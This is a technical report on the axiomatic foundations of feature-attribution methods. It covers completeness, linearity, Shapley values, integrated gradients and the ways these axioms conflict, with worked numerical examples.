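# Can the axioms for explanation methods hold together? Completeness, linearity and the limits of axiomatic attribution

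## What are attribution axioms, and when are they consistent?

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its share of that output. If a bank's model scores a loan application, an attribution splits the score between income, existing debt and the model's other inputs. Interaction measures also give numbers to groups of features, because two features together can have an effect that neither has alone. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations ranked the features in the same order.

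It is hard to tell which attribution method is right, because nobody knows the correct shares in advance. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the model's inputs. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that one writes down first and then requires of any method. The approach comes from game theory and economics, where the same mathematics is used to split the cost of a joint project among partners. Two axioms matter most. Completeness requires the shares to sum to the whole, and linearity requires the explanation of a sum of models to be the sum of their explanations.

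### The value function

Let F be a model that takes n features and returns one number. For a classifier with many outputs, F is the score of a single class. An attribution compares one input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For an image network, the usual first choice is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

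For fixed x and x′, each set S of features defines a mixed input that takes the features in S from x and all others from x′. The value function v(S) is the model's output on that mixed input, so it equals F(x′) when S is empty and F(x) when S contains every feature. Some papers, including *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), subtract F(x′) so that v is zero when S is empty.

One small model will serve as the example from here on:

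f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

Its value function is v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 2 and v({1,2}) = 9. The total to explain is 9.

Filling in baseline values is one way to make a feature absent, and Sarpong and Commey describe two others. The marginal value function draws the missing features from a reference distribution and averages the outputs. The conditional value function averages the outputs over inputs that are plausible given the known features. The two agree when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise, so defining "the output when only S is present" requires a modelling decision before any axiom is applied.

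### Möbius coefficients

Separately the two features of the example add 1 and 2, and together they add 9. The missing 6 appears only when both are present. The Möbius coefficient m(S), which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, measures this surplus for any group:

m(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T).

For the pair this gives 9 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 6, and for the single features it gives 1 and 2. The coefficients rebuild the value function by plain addition:

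v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S.

So v({1,2}) = 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) notes that the values of v and the Möbius coefficients determine each other. A product game is a value function that equals 1 when every feature of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Every value function that is zero when no features are present is a weighted sum of product games, and the weights are the Möbius coefficients. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives that switching on a feature adds exactly the coefficients of the groups it completes, so its effect depends on which other features are already present. Feature 1 adds 1 when it comes alone and 1 + 6 = 7 when feature 2 is already there.

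A model with ten features has 1,023 coefficients for non-empty groups, but an attribution has only ten numbers, so it can't report each coefficient separately. In the example, feature 1 should clearly get its own 1 and feature 2 its own 2, and the only dispute is how to assign the 6.

An interaction index assigns a number to every group of features up to a chosen size, called its order. An order-2 index avoids the dispute in the example by reporting 1 and 2 for the single features and 6 for the pair. The dispute returns with the product x1·x2·x3, because its whole coefficient belongs to a group of three, and an order-2 index cannot report a number for a group that large. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats attributions as the order-1 case of the same construction, so one list of axioms can cover both.

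### The axioms

A_i(F) denotes the attribution to feature i, with input and baseline fixed, and I_S(F) denotes the number that an interaction index gives to group S.

Completeness is the equation

A_1(F) + … + A_n(F) = F(x) − F(x′).

For an interaction index, the sum runs over all non-empty groups up to the order, including single features, and this report calls the axiom interaction completeness. Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and machine-learning papers also call it "local accuracy" or "summation-to-delta". The usual argument for completeness is that it gives the values a unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that, under completeness, a value of 6 means that the group moved the output by 6. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most where people use the model's score as a quantity, as in an insurance premium, and less where they only want the top label.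 Sensible-looking rules can violate completeness. Gevaert and Saeys consider a rule that gives each player the average value of all the groups it belongs to. In the example, feature 1 would get (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and feature 2 would get (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, which add up to 10.5 instead of the total of 9.

Linearity says that for any models F and G and any numbers a and b,

A_i(aF + bG) = a·A_i(F) + b·A_i(G).

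Linearity requires the attributions for a combined model af + bg to equal a times the attributions for f plus b times the attributions for g. For example, if a bank averages two scoring models, the explanation of the average should be the average of the two explanations. Doubling a model's output should double the attributions. Game theorists often assume only the case a = b = 1, called "additivity". Linearity is also the main tool in the proofs, since it lets us split a model into simple pieces and explain each piece separately.

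The dummy axiom covers features that the model does not use. If F never changes when x_i changes, then

A_i(F) = 0, and I_S(F) = 0 for every group S that contains i.

This axiom is also called "null player", "null feature" or "sensitivity(b)". *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) justifies it on the grounds that the model does not refer to the feature at all. The averaging rule fails this axiom too, because it would give an unused third feature in the example (0 + 1 + 2 + 9)/4 = 3 rather than 0.

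In game theory, a feature is "unused" in this axiom's sense if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, which is a different condition from the model ignoring the feature. For example, if F = x1 and x2 always equals x1 in the data, knowing x2 determines x1, so the conditional value function gives v({2}) = v({1}) even though F does not depend on x2. A feature the model ignores cannot change v when absent features are set to a fixed baseline.

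Symmetry says that if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither feature, then

A_i(F) = A_j(F).

There is no reason to treat two features differently if they play the same role. The neural network literature usually states a related axiom, "symmetry-preserving", in terms of the model itself. It requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes F and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. Features 1 and 2 are not symmetric in the example, because 1 is not 2, but they are symmetric in the term 6·x1·x2 taken alone.

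Implementation invariance (also "model invariance") requires that

if F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then A_i(F) = A_i(G).

Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which weights it produced. A program could compute the example as x1·(1 + 6·x2) + 2·x2 or as x1 + x2·(2 + 6·x1). A rule that credits each bracketed product to the variable outside the bracket gives (7, 2) for the first program and (1, 8) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, break this axiom. Any method that computes its answer from v alone satisfies the axiom.

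### No method, one method, or many

A set of axioms is consistent when at least one method satisfies all of them. There may be exactly one such method or several, and the example shows the difference.

Completeness, linearity and dummy together allow more than one attribution for f. By linearity, we can split f into x1, 2·x2 and 6·x1·x2, attribute each piece separately and add the results. The first piece doesn't depend on feature 2, so dummy gives feature 2 nothing and completeness gives feature 1 the full 1. Likewise, feature 2 gets the full 2 from the second piece. For the third piece, the axioms require only that the shares sum to 6. If feature 1 gets p of it, the attributions are (1 + p, 8 − p). One rule switches on feature 1 first, then feature 2, and credits each feature with the change it causes. This rule has p = 0 and gives (1, 8). The opposite order has p = 6 and gives (7, 2).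 Both rules satisfy all three axioms on every model, as does any fixed mixture of the two, so this is a case of plurality.

The two features are interchangeable in 6·x1·x2, so adding the symmetry axiom requires p to be 3 and gives the attribution (4, 5). Only one method now satisfies all the axioms, and for any number of features it is the Shapley value, a rule from 1953.

A small change to the wording of an axiom can make a consistent set of axioms inconsistent. Suppose completeness requires the attributions to sum to F(x) itself, with no baseline subtracted. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that this version fails for a constant model such as F = 5. No feature affects the output, so dummy requires every attribution to be zero, but completeness requires them to sum to 5. They also consider a stronger symmetry axiom, under which a symmetric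 model must give two features equal attributions even when their values differ. Their model adds one point if x1 ≥ 0 and one point if x2 ≥ 0, and both features are negative at the baseline. When x1 is positive and x2 is negative, completeness, linearity and dummy require attributions of (1, 0), but strong symmetry requires equal ones. The ordinary symmetry axiom avoids this conflict because it does not apply to features with unequal values.

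A uniqueness proof shows only that one method satisfies a particular list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that several different lists each single out integrated gradients, a rival of the Shapley value that averages the model's slopes between baseline and input. So two methods can both be "the unique one", each for its own list. The Shapley value also depends on the value function, so it can give different answers for the same model and input without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x1·x2 alone, and the same thing happens in the example here. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Shapley value from (4, 5) to (0, 8), because feature 1 no longer differs from its baseline and feature 2 gets the whole 6 from the product term.

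Every such result also depends on the class of models it covers. If the class contains only additive models, with no products between features, then completeness, linearity and dummy already determine every attribution, and symmetry adds no further constraint. A theorem about failure must assume that the class is rich enough because, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, most methods describe linear models correctly. Their theorem assumes that the class contains enough piecewise-linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

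Overlooking the class of functions has led to at least one false theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method moves from baseline to input along some route and credits each feature with the change in output while that feature moves. The theorem they relied on considers only routes on which no feature reverses direction. It came from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. In neural networks, the output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the claim fails for these networks.

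In the example, one possible route raises feature 2, raises feature 1, lowers feature 2, lowers feature 1, and then raises feature 2 and feature 1 again. The attribution is 7 − 1 + 7 = 13 for feature 1 and 2 − 8 + 2 = −4 for feature 2. The sum is 9, and all four axioms hold. Yet f always rises as feature 2 goes from 0 to 1, so a negative share is absurd, and no average of routes that never lower a feature could produce it. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. In the example, this confines p to the range from 0 to 6.

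### "Complete" and "linear" in other papers

Some papers appear to contradict each other only because they define the same terms differently. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in the usual sense, averaging over baselines where needed, but their "linear" is a narrower condition. It applies only to additive models and requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own part of the sum were the whole model, so it does not determine how to attribute 6·x1·x2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call an explanation complete if some function can recover the model's output from the explanation and the input, whether or not the attributions sum to any particular value. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, call a ranking of features complete if it decides every pair, and they warn in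 a footnote that this is not the summing axiom. Their impossibility theorem therefore does not rule out completeness as defined above.

The same authors, however, wrongly report that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey make a similar mistake when they write that the theorem rules out any method with a small set of reasonable properties. Bilodeau and colleagues name two popular methods, SHAP (based on the Shapley value) and integrated gradients, as both complete and linear. They prove that such methods can do no better than random guessing when a user wants to infer how the model behaves near the input.

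That misreading mixes up two questions. The first is mathematical and asks which of these axioms can hold together, for single features and for groups, and over which models. The second is whether satisfying them makes an explanation good. Some designers already do without the axioms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's output to its internal representations and weights, is neither complete nor linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, because it only compares scores with one another, and adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. When designers do build a method to satisfy the axioms, the worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking quality once people aim at it.

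## Can one method for single features be both complete and linear?

Yes, and the simplest such method fits on one line. Give feature 1 the whole change in output and every other feature nothing:

A_1(F) = F(x) − F(x′), and A_i(F) = 0 for every other feature i.

The shares sum to the total, so the method is complete. The change in aF + bG is a times the change in F plus b times the change in G, so the method is also linear. But it is worthless, because it gives feature 1 full credit even for a model that depends only on feature 2. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2 with a total of 9, it gives 9 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. An equal split, 4.5 to each feature, is also complete and linear and even satisfies symmetry, but in other models it would credit features that the model does not use. Completeness and linearity are therefore easy to combine, but whether the result is meaningful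 depends on which other axioms are added.

### Neither axiom implies the other

A common way to explain a linear model is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For other models, the output's slope at the input can replace the coefficient, and each feature's attribution is its slope times its change from the baseline. This rule is linear, because the slopes of a sum are the sums of the slopes. It is not complete, because at (1, 1) the slopes of f are 7 and 8, which add up to 15 instead of 9.

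*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm's import bill, which is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, but the bill rose by only 86.

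One repair is to multiply all the shares by the factor that makes them sum correctly. The rescaled rule is complete wherever that factor exists, but it is no longer linear. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). For the model x1, the rescaled shares are (1, 0). The model x2² has slope 2 at the input, so its raw shares are (0, 2), which rescale to (0, 1). Linearity would then require (1, 1) for the model x1 + x2². The raw shares for that model are (1, 2) and its total change is 2, so the rescaled rule gives (2/3, 4/3) instead. Feature 1 loses a third of its share because the x2² term, which doesn't involve feature 1, is steep at the input.

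Rescaling cannot help where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, and multiplying it by any factor still gives 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

### Shapley's theorem

With dummy and symmetry added to completeness and linearity, only one attribution remains. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, records. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols,

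A_i(v) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features of S come before feature i.

The uniqueness proof uses the product games from the previous section. In the game for a set T, multiplied by a number c, a feature outside T never changes v, so it gets nothing by the dummy axiom. Any two features in T play the same role, so they get equal shares by symmetry. The shares sum to c by completeness, so each feature in T gets c/|T|.

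Since any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games, with the Möbius coefficients m(T) as the numbers c, linearity lets us add up the shares:

A_i(v) = the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i.

At most one method therefore satisfies the four axioms. The average over orders does satisfy them. In any single order, the changes add up to the total, each change is linear in v, and a dummy feature changes nothing. If two features are symmetric, swapping their places in an order also swaps the changes they cause, so their averages are equal. The two formulas agree because, in a product game, the last feature of T to arrive causes the whole change, and each feature of T is equally likely to be last.

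In the running example, feature 1 gets 1 + 6/2 = 4 and feature 2 gets 2 + 6/2 = 5. For the import bill, the same rule assigns about 62.3 of the increase to the price, 15.1 to the exchange rate and 8.6 to the amount, which add up to the total increase of 86.

The proof needs dummy to rule out the equal split and completeness to rule out the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all groups with equal weight. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the Banzhaf value gives each feature 1/4, so a quarter of the output goes unexplained.

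### Dropping symmetry, or linearity

The orders need not count equally. A random-order value assigns a probability to each order and gives every feature its expected change. According to Khmelnitskaya's *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999), Robert Weber showed in 1988 that these are exactly the methods left when a positivity axiom replaces symmetry. Positivity forbids negative shares when adding a feature never lowers v. In the example, the random-order values are all the mixtures of (1, 8) and (7, 2). Without positivity, the weights on the orders must still sum to 1 but may be negative. Weights of 3/2 on (7, 2) and −1/2 on (1, 8) give (10, −1), and the method is still complete and linear.

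A designer who knows that one feature causes another might deliberately choose unequal weights so that the cause enters first. *Value theory without symmetry* describes a convenient way to set such weights, in which each player (here, a feature) arrives at its own random time between 0 and 1. A feature that tends to arrive late receives more of the credit for the products it belongs to.

Of the axioms, linearity looks the most like a mathematical convenience, and Peyton Young showed in 1985 that it can be replaced with marginality. Marginality requires that a feature's share depend only on its own marginal contributions, the amounts by which it changes v when it joins each group. The Shapley value is still the only method that satisfies completeness, symmetry and marginality.

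The running example shows how the proof works:

- In 6·x1·x2, symmetry and completeness give each feature 3.
- In x1 + 6·x1·x2, feature 2 still adds 0 alone and 6 after feature 1. Its marginal contributions are the same as before, so it still gets 3. The total is 7, which leaves 4 for feature 1.
- In f itself, feature 1 adds 1 alone and 7 after feature 2, exactly as in x1 + 6·x1·x2. It therefore gets 4 again, and completeness leaves 5 for feature 2.

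No step of the proof added up the attributions of separate models, so anyone who accepts Young's three axioms gets a linear method even if they reject linearity as an axiom.

Khmelnitskaya extended this to random-order values. For three or more players, these are exactly the values that satisfy completeness, marginality, dummy and a monotonicity axiom, so linearity again follows without being assumed. For two players, linearity can fail. Her counterexample gives player 1 its smallest marginal contribution and player 2 its largest. Applied to features, this rule gives (0, 6) for 6·x1·x2 and (−6, 0) for −6·x1·x2. These attributions sum to (−6, 6), but the two models sum to the zero model, for which the rule gives (0, 0).

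Young's result needs symmetry. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP claimed that his other axioms made symmetry redundant, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* refutes this with the product x1·x2·x3. Adding the features in one fixed order gives all the attribution to the last feature, yet this rule satisfies every axiom that the SHAP paper kept.

### Path methods and integrated gradients

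The Shapley value uses the model's output only at mixed inputs, where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. The brightness of a pixel can also take every value in between, and path methods make use of those values. Choose a route γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. Feature i gets

A_i(F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt.

The integrand is the slope in feature i times the speed at which feature i is moving, which is that feature's contribution to the output's rate of change. By the chain rule, these contributions add up to the full rate of change, so the integrals add up to F(x) − F(x′). Slopes and integrals are both linear in F, and a feature with no effect has slope zero. Path methods therefore satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy.

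The argument for linearity depends on using one fixed route for all models. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the route to the model to reduce noise in the attributions. It remains complete, but F, G and F + G can each have a different route, so the attributions for F and G need not add up to those for F + G.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the choice of route geometrically. For the product x1·x2, the route runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside the unit square, with x1 on the horizontal axis. Feature 1's share is the area below the route, and feature 2's is the area above it. A route along the edges gives everything to one feature, while the diagonal gives each feature half.

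Integrated gradients is the path method that uses the straight line:

IG_i(F) = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the running example, the slopes along the line are 1 + 6t and 2 + 6t, and their averages are 4 and 5, the same as the Shapley value. Sun and Sundararajan proved that this agreement holds for any sum of a multilinear function, in which no variable is multiplied by itself, and an additive function. Only one method satisfies completeness, dummy, additivity, a positivity axiom, equal treatment of all variables and independence from units of measurement on these functions, though several methods satisfy them on other functions.

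Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem covers cost functions that are zero at zero demand, vary smoothly and never fall as any demand rises, and methods whose shares are never negative. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, such a method satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods along monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The weights may depend on the baseline and the input but not on the cost function.

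The Shapley value belongs to this family as the equal average of n! routes, each of which moves one feature at a time along the edges of the box between baseline and input. If we split every feature's change into many small steps and compute the Shapley value with each step as a separate player, the random routes concentrate around the diagonal as the steps shrink. For smooth functions, the result then approaches integrated gradients.

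### How the uniqueness claim of 2017 failed

Sundararajan and colleagues supported integrated gradients with the claim about path methods described in the previous section and a second claim, that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They conceded in a remark that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, satisfy the same axioms. Their uniqueness claim therefore applied only to methods that use a single path, and it was false even for those.

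The claim about path methods relied on Friedman's theorem but omitted his assumptions about costs. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample, the product x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output and feature 2 are 0 at both points, but a path through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives the features shares of (1, −1). If the input is (1, 1), a path can circle the unit square k times before it takes the diagonal, which gives shares of (0.5 + k, 0.5 − k). Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance therefore put no limit on the size of the shares.

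Aumann and Shapley (1968) guarded against this by including positivity among their axioms in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, whose theory is the source of integrated gradients. The 2022 repair, non-decreasing positivity, restores that axiom for machine-learning models. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is at least an average of paths, including paths that turn back.

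Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the claim about symmetry. The symmetry-preserving axiom does not cover features whose values differ at the input or at the baseline, and there the route is free to bend. Their own example of a bent route can reverse direction for some inputs, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply one that never does:

γ_i(t) = x_i′ + (x_i − x_i′) · t^k, with k = (x_i − x_i′)².

From (0, 0) to (1, 1), this path is the straight line. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), feature 2 completes more of its change early on than feature 1 does, so the attributions for the product x1·x2 are (0.4, 0.1), whereas integrated gradients gives (0.25, 0.25). Other path methods also satisfy a stronger symmetry axiom, which compares a case with its mirror image even when the two features have different values.

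*The many Shapley values* gave a different uniqueness proof for integrated gradients in 2020. It relied on a reduction to cost sharing that fails for the same reason, since the reduction does not rule out negative shares for increasing functions.

### Four lists that do single out integrated gradients

The 2025 journal version of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, rigorously establishes the uniqueness of integrated gradients under four separate lists of assumptions. Its results for neural networks cover those built from smooth layers and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. These results apply wherever integrated gradients exists. It does not exist, for example, for max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the gradient is undefined along the whole line.

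| Distinctive assumption | Rest of the list | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The method uses a single monotone path | Symmetry-preserving, affine scale invariance | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy; for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity, or a version of symmetric monotonicity adapted to kinks | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
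| Products of powers are split in proportion to the exponents | Linearity, continuity under Taylor approximation | Analytic models only (those that a Taylor series represents near every point) |

Affine scale invariance requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not alter the attributions. This rules out the bent route above. If we measure feature 2 in units half as large, its input value of 0.5 becomes 1, the route becomes straight, and the attribution changes from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), although the model and the case are the same.

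Proportionality requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the total to be divided is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the 5 to 1 ratio that the axiom requires, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more natural for investors who put money into a common pot than for features of a model.

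Symmetric monotonicity compares features by their shares per unit of change in the feature. If one feature's slope is never larger than another's between baseline and input, its share per unit must not be larger either. In (x1 + x2)³ the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the shares per unit must be equal. Integrated gradients gives both features 36 per unit, while the Shapley value gives 34 per unit to feature 1 and 46 per unit to feature 2.

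The Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Each of the four lists of axioms must therefore include another assumption that excludes it, and the case for integrated gradients is only as strong as the case for that assumption. For example, requiring a single path saves computation, but it is hard to see why a good explanation could not average over two paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

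### Equal halves or a hundred to one

The methods disagree most because of the assumption about exponents. For x1^100·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the output is 2^101. The Shapley value gives each feature half of that output, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2.

Both answers follow from what the methods measure. The output is zero if either feature is absent, so the two features are equally necessary and the Shapley value divides the credit equally. Along the straight line the output is 2^101·t^101, and at every point feature 1 contributes 100 times as much to its growth as feature 2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function, because feature 1 enters the multiplication a hundred times. Their criticism is persuasive if the features can vary by degrees. If each feature is a switch that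 is on or off, the points between the ends of the line are inputs that cannot occur, and the equal split is the better answer.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ just as much when a function has a kink. Take min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives feature 1 the whole change of 1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

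The choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value often depends on practical constraints. Integrated gradients needs slopes, so it does not work for models made of decision trees. The exact Shapley value needs the output for every subset of features, which is impractical for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with its 10,000 features. Even estimating it by adding the pixels in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. With a black baseline, integrated gradients evaluates the network on dimmer copies of the image, while the Shapley value uses patchworks of image pixels and black pixels, which are probably further from anything in the training data.

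### One theorem, many Shapley values

Shapley's theorem singles out one attribution for each value function, but it does not determine which value function to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* lists several published methods that all apply Shapley's formula to a prediction but give different answers, because they remove features in different ways.

One way to estimate the conditional value function from training data is to set v(S) to the model's average output over the examples that match the input on every feature in S. If the features are precise measurements and no two examples share a value, any one feature is enough to identify the example being explained, so v(S) = F(x) for every non-empty S. All features then play the same role in v, so symmetry gives them equal shares whatever the model computes. This is the worthless equal split from the start of this section,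 even though all four axioms hold for v.

The same paper demonstrates the problem on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. A linear model trained to predict the progress of the disease used only three of them: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional Shapley value gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, whereas the version with a fixed baseline gave them zero. After the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten conditional attributions became identical. Treating patients with similar values as matches reduces this sensitivity, but the attributions then depend on a similarity threshold that no axiom specifies.

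For any fixed set of features and fixed data, the conditional value function is linear in the model, and so is the Shapley value computed from it. *The many Shapley values* also mistakenly reports that the conditional version violates linearity. In its example, the attribution to feature y is 22.5 for the model y², 0 for the model x and 13.25 for their sum. The first two numbers come from games that leave out the unused feature. If both features are kept in every game, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which sum to 13.25.

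A fixed baseline gives no credit to unused features, but somebody has to choose it. That choice can be useful. If a bank explains a refusal using a baseline with the applicant's own age, age gets zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. Where no baseline stands out, one can average the attributions over baselines drawn from the data, but the result then depends on the distribution used. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), with data in which half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), baselines drawn from these cases give each feature 1/4. If the two baseline values are drawn independently of each other, as in some methods, each feature gets 3/8. Even the total attribution differs, because the average baseline output is 1/2 in the first version and 1/4 in the second, which leaves totals of 1/2 and 3/4.

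## Which other requirements clash with completeness, linearity or faithfulness?

Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry can all hold at once, but people usually want more from an explanation than these four axioms guarantee. They may want the attributions to match the model's slopes, a score of zero to mean that a feature has no effect, or the ranking to stay the same after retraining. Several of these requirements contradict completeness or linearity, and others contradict each other under any attribution method. Most of the proofs need only one or two features, so the conflicts are not limited to large networks.

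### Attributions that depend only on the local slope

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, its output is a linear function, w·x + b, with fixed weights w and a fixed constant b. Under a requirement that Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence on the input, attributions must depend only on the region's w and b, so they are constant within the region. The gradient satisfies this requirement because it equals w throughout the region.

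Attributions that stay constant within a region cannot sum to F(x) − F(x′) throughout it if the model has a nonzero slope there, because the output changes while their sum does not. This happens even for the model F = x1. However, a reader who knows the slopes of a linear model can multiply them by the changes in the features and recover the total. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use their looser definition of completeness, which requires only that some function recover the output from the attributions and the input.

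The conflict remains under the looser definition. With D features, a region has D + 1 parameters (the D weights and b), but an attribution has only D numbers, so some two models with different parameters in the region must share the same attributions. Their outputs differ somewhere in the region, so no function can recover both from the attributions. This argument also requires the attributions to vary continuously with the parameters, which the paper does not state. Without that condition, one number could encode two parameters by interleaving their digits, although people could not read the result as an explanation.

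A similar argument applies when the function must recover the change from a baseline, except in networks without constants or when the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

Integrated gradients is complete, so it must violate weak dependence. Let the output be x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients then gives these attributions:

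- (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5)
- (4, 4) at the input (2, 2)
- (10, 6) at the input (4, 4)

The slopes are 3 and 1 at all three inputs, yet the more important feature changes from feature 2 to feature 1. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but it is less so given that the line from the baseline first crosses a region where feature 2 has the larger slope. Integrated gradients reflects that region because it describes the whole change from the baseline, whereas the gradient describes only a small change from the current input.

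Their way out is to report more numbers. A "full gradient" also gives an attribution to every constant b_k inside the network, and for ReLU networks the two parts sum exactly to the output:

F(x) = the sum of x_i · ∂F/∂x_i over all features + the sum of b_k · ∂F/∂b_k over all constants.

The drawback is that some of the credit no longer belongs to any feature. The one-feature network from the previous section, which levels off at 1, can be written as F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the feature gets 0 and the constant in front gets the whole output of 1. The same function can also be written as x − ReLU(x − 1), but then the constant inside the ReLU unit gets the credit, so the split among constants violates implementation invariance.

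### Zero scores for features that matter

The dummy axiom gives a feature a score of zero if the model does not use it, but a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output. One example is F = x1 − 2·x1·x2 with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Its value function is v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = −1. Feature 1 raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. But resetting feature 1 to its baseline changes the output from −1 to 0.

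Every linear method sometimes gives zero to a feature that the model depends on. Suppose a method gives feature 1 the attribution p for the model x1 and q for the model x1·x2. If q is 0, the product is already such a case. If q is not 0, consider the model q·x1 − p·x1·x2. By linearity, feature 1 gets q·p − p·q = 0, although the model depends on it. The argument does not use completeness, but it does need products between features. In a purely additive model, a complete, linear method that satisfies dummy gives a feature zero only when that feature's own term has not changed from its baseline value.

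With ten features, the Shapley value averages 512 marginal contributions for each feature, so they can cancel in many ways. Averaging their absolute values instead would give each feature in the example a score of 1, and a score of zero would mean that the feature never changes v. But this rule is not linear, and it is not complete either, because the scores add up to 2 while the output changes by −1. The other option is to report the interaction separately, which raises the consistency questions discussed in the next section.

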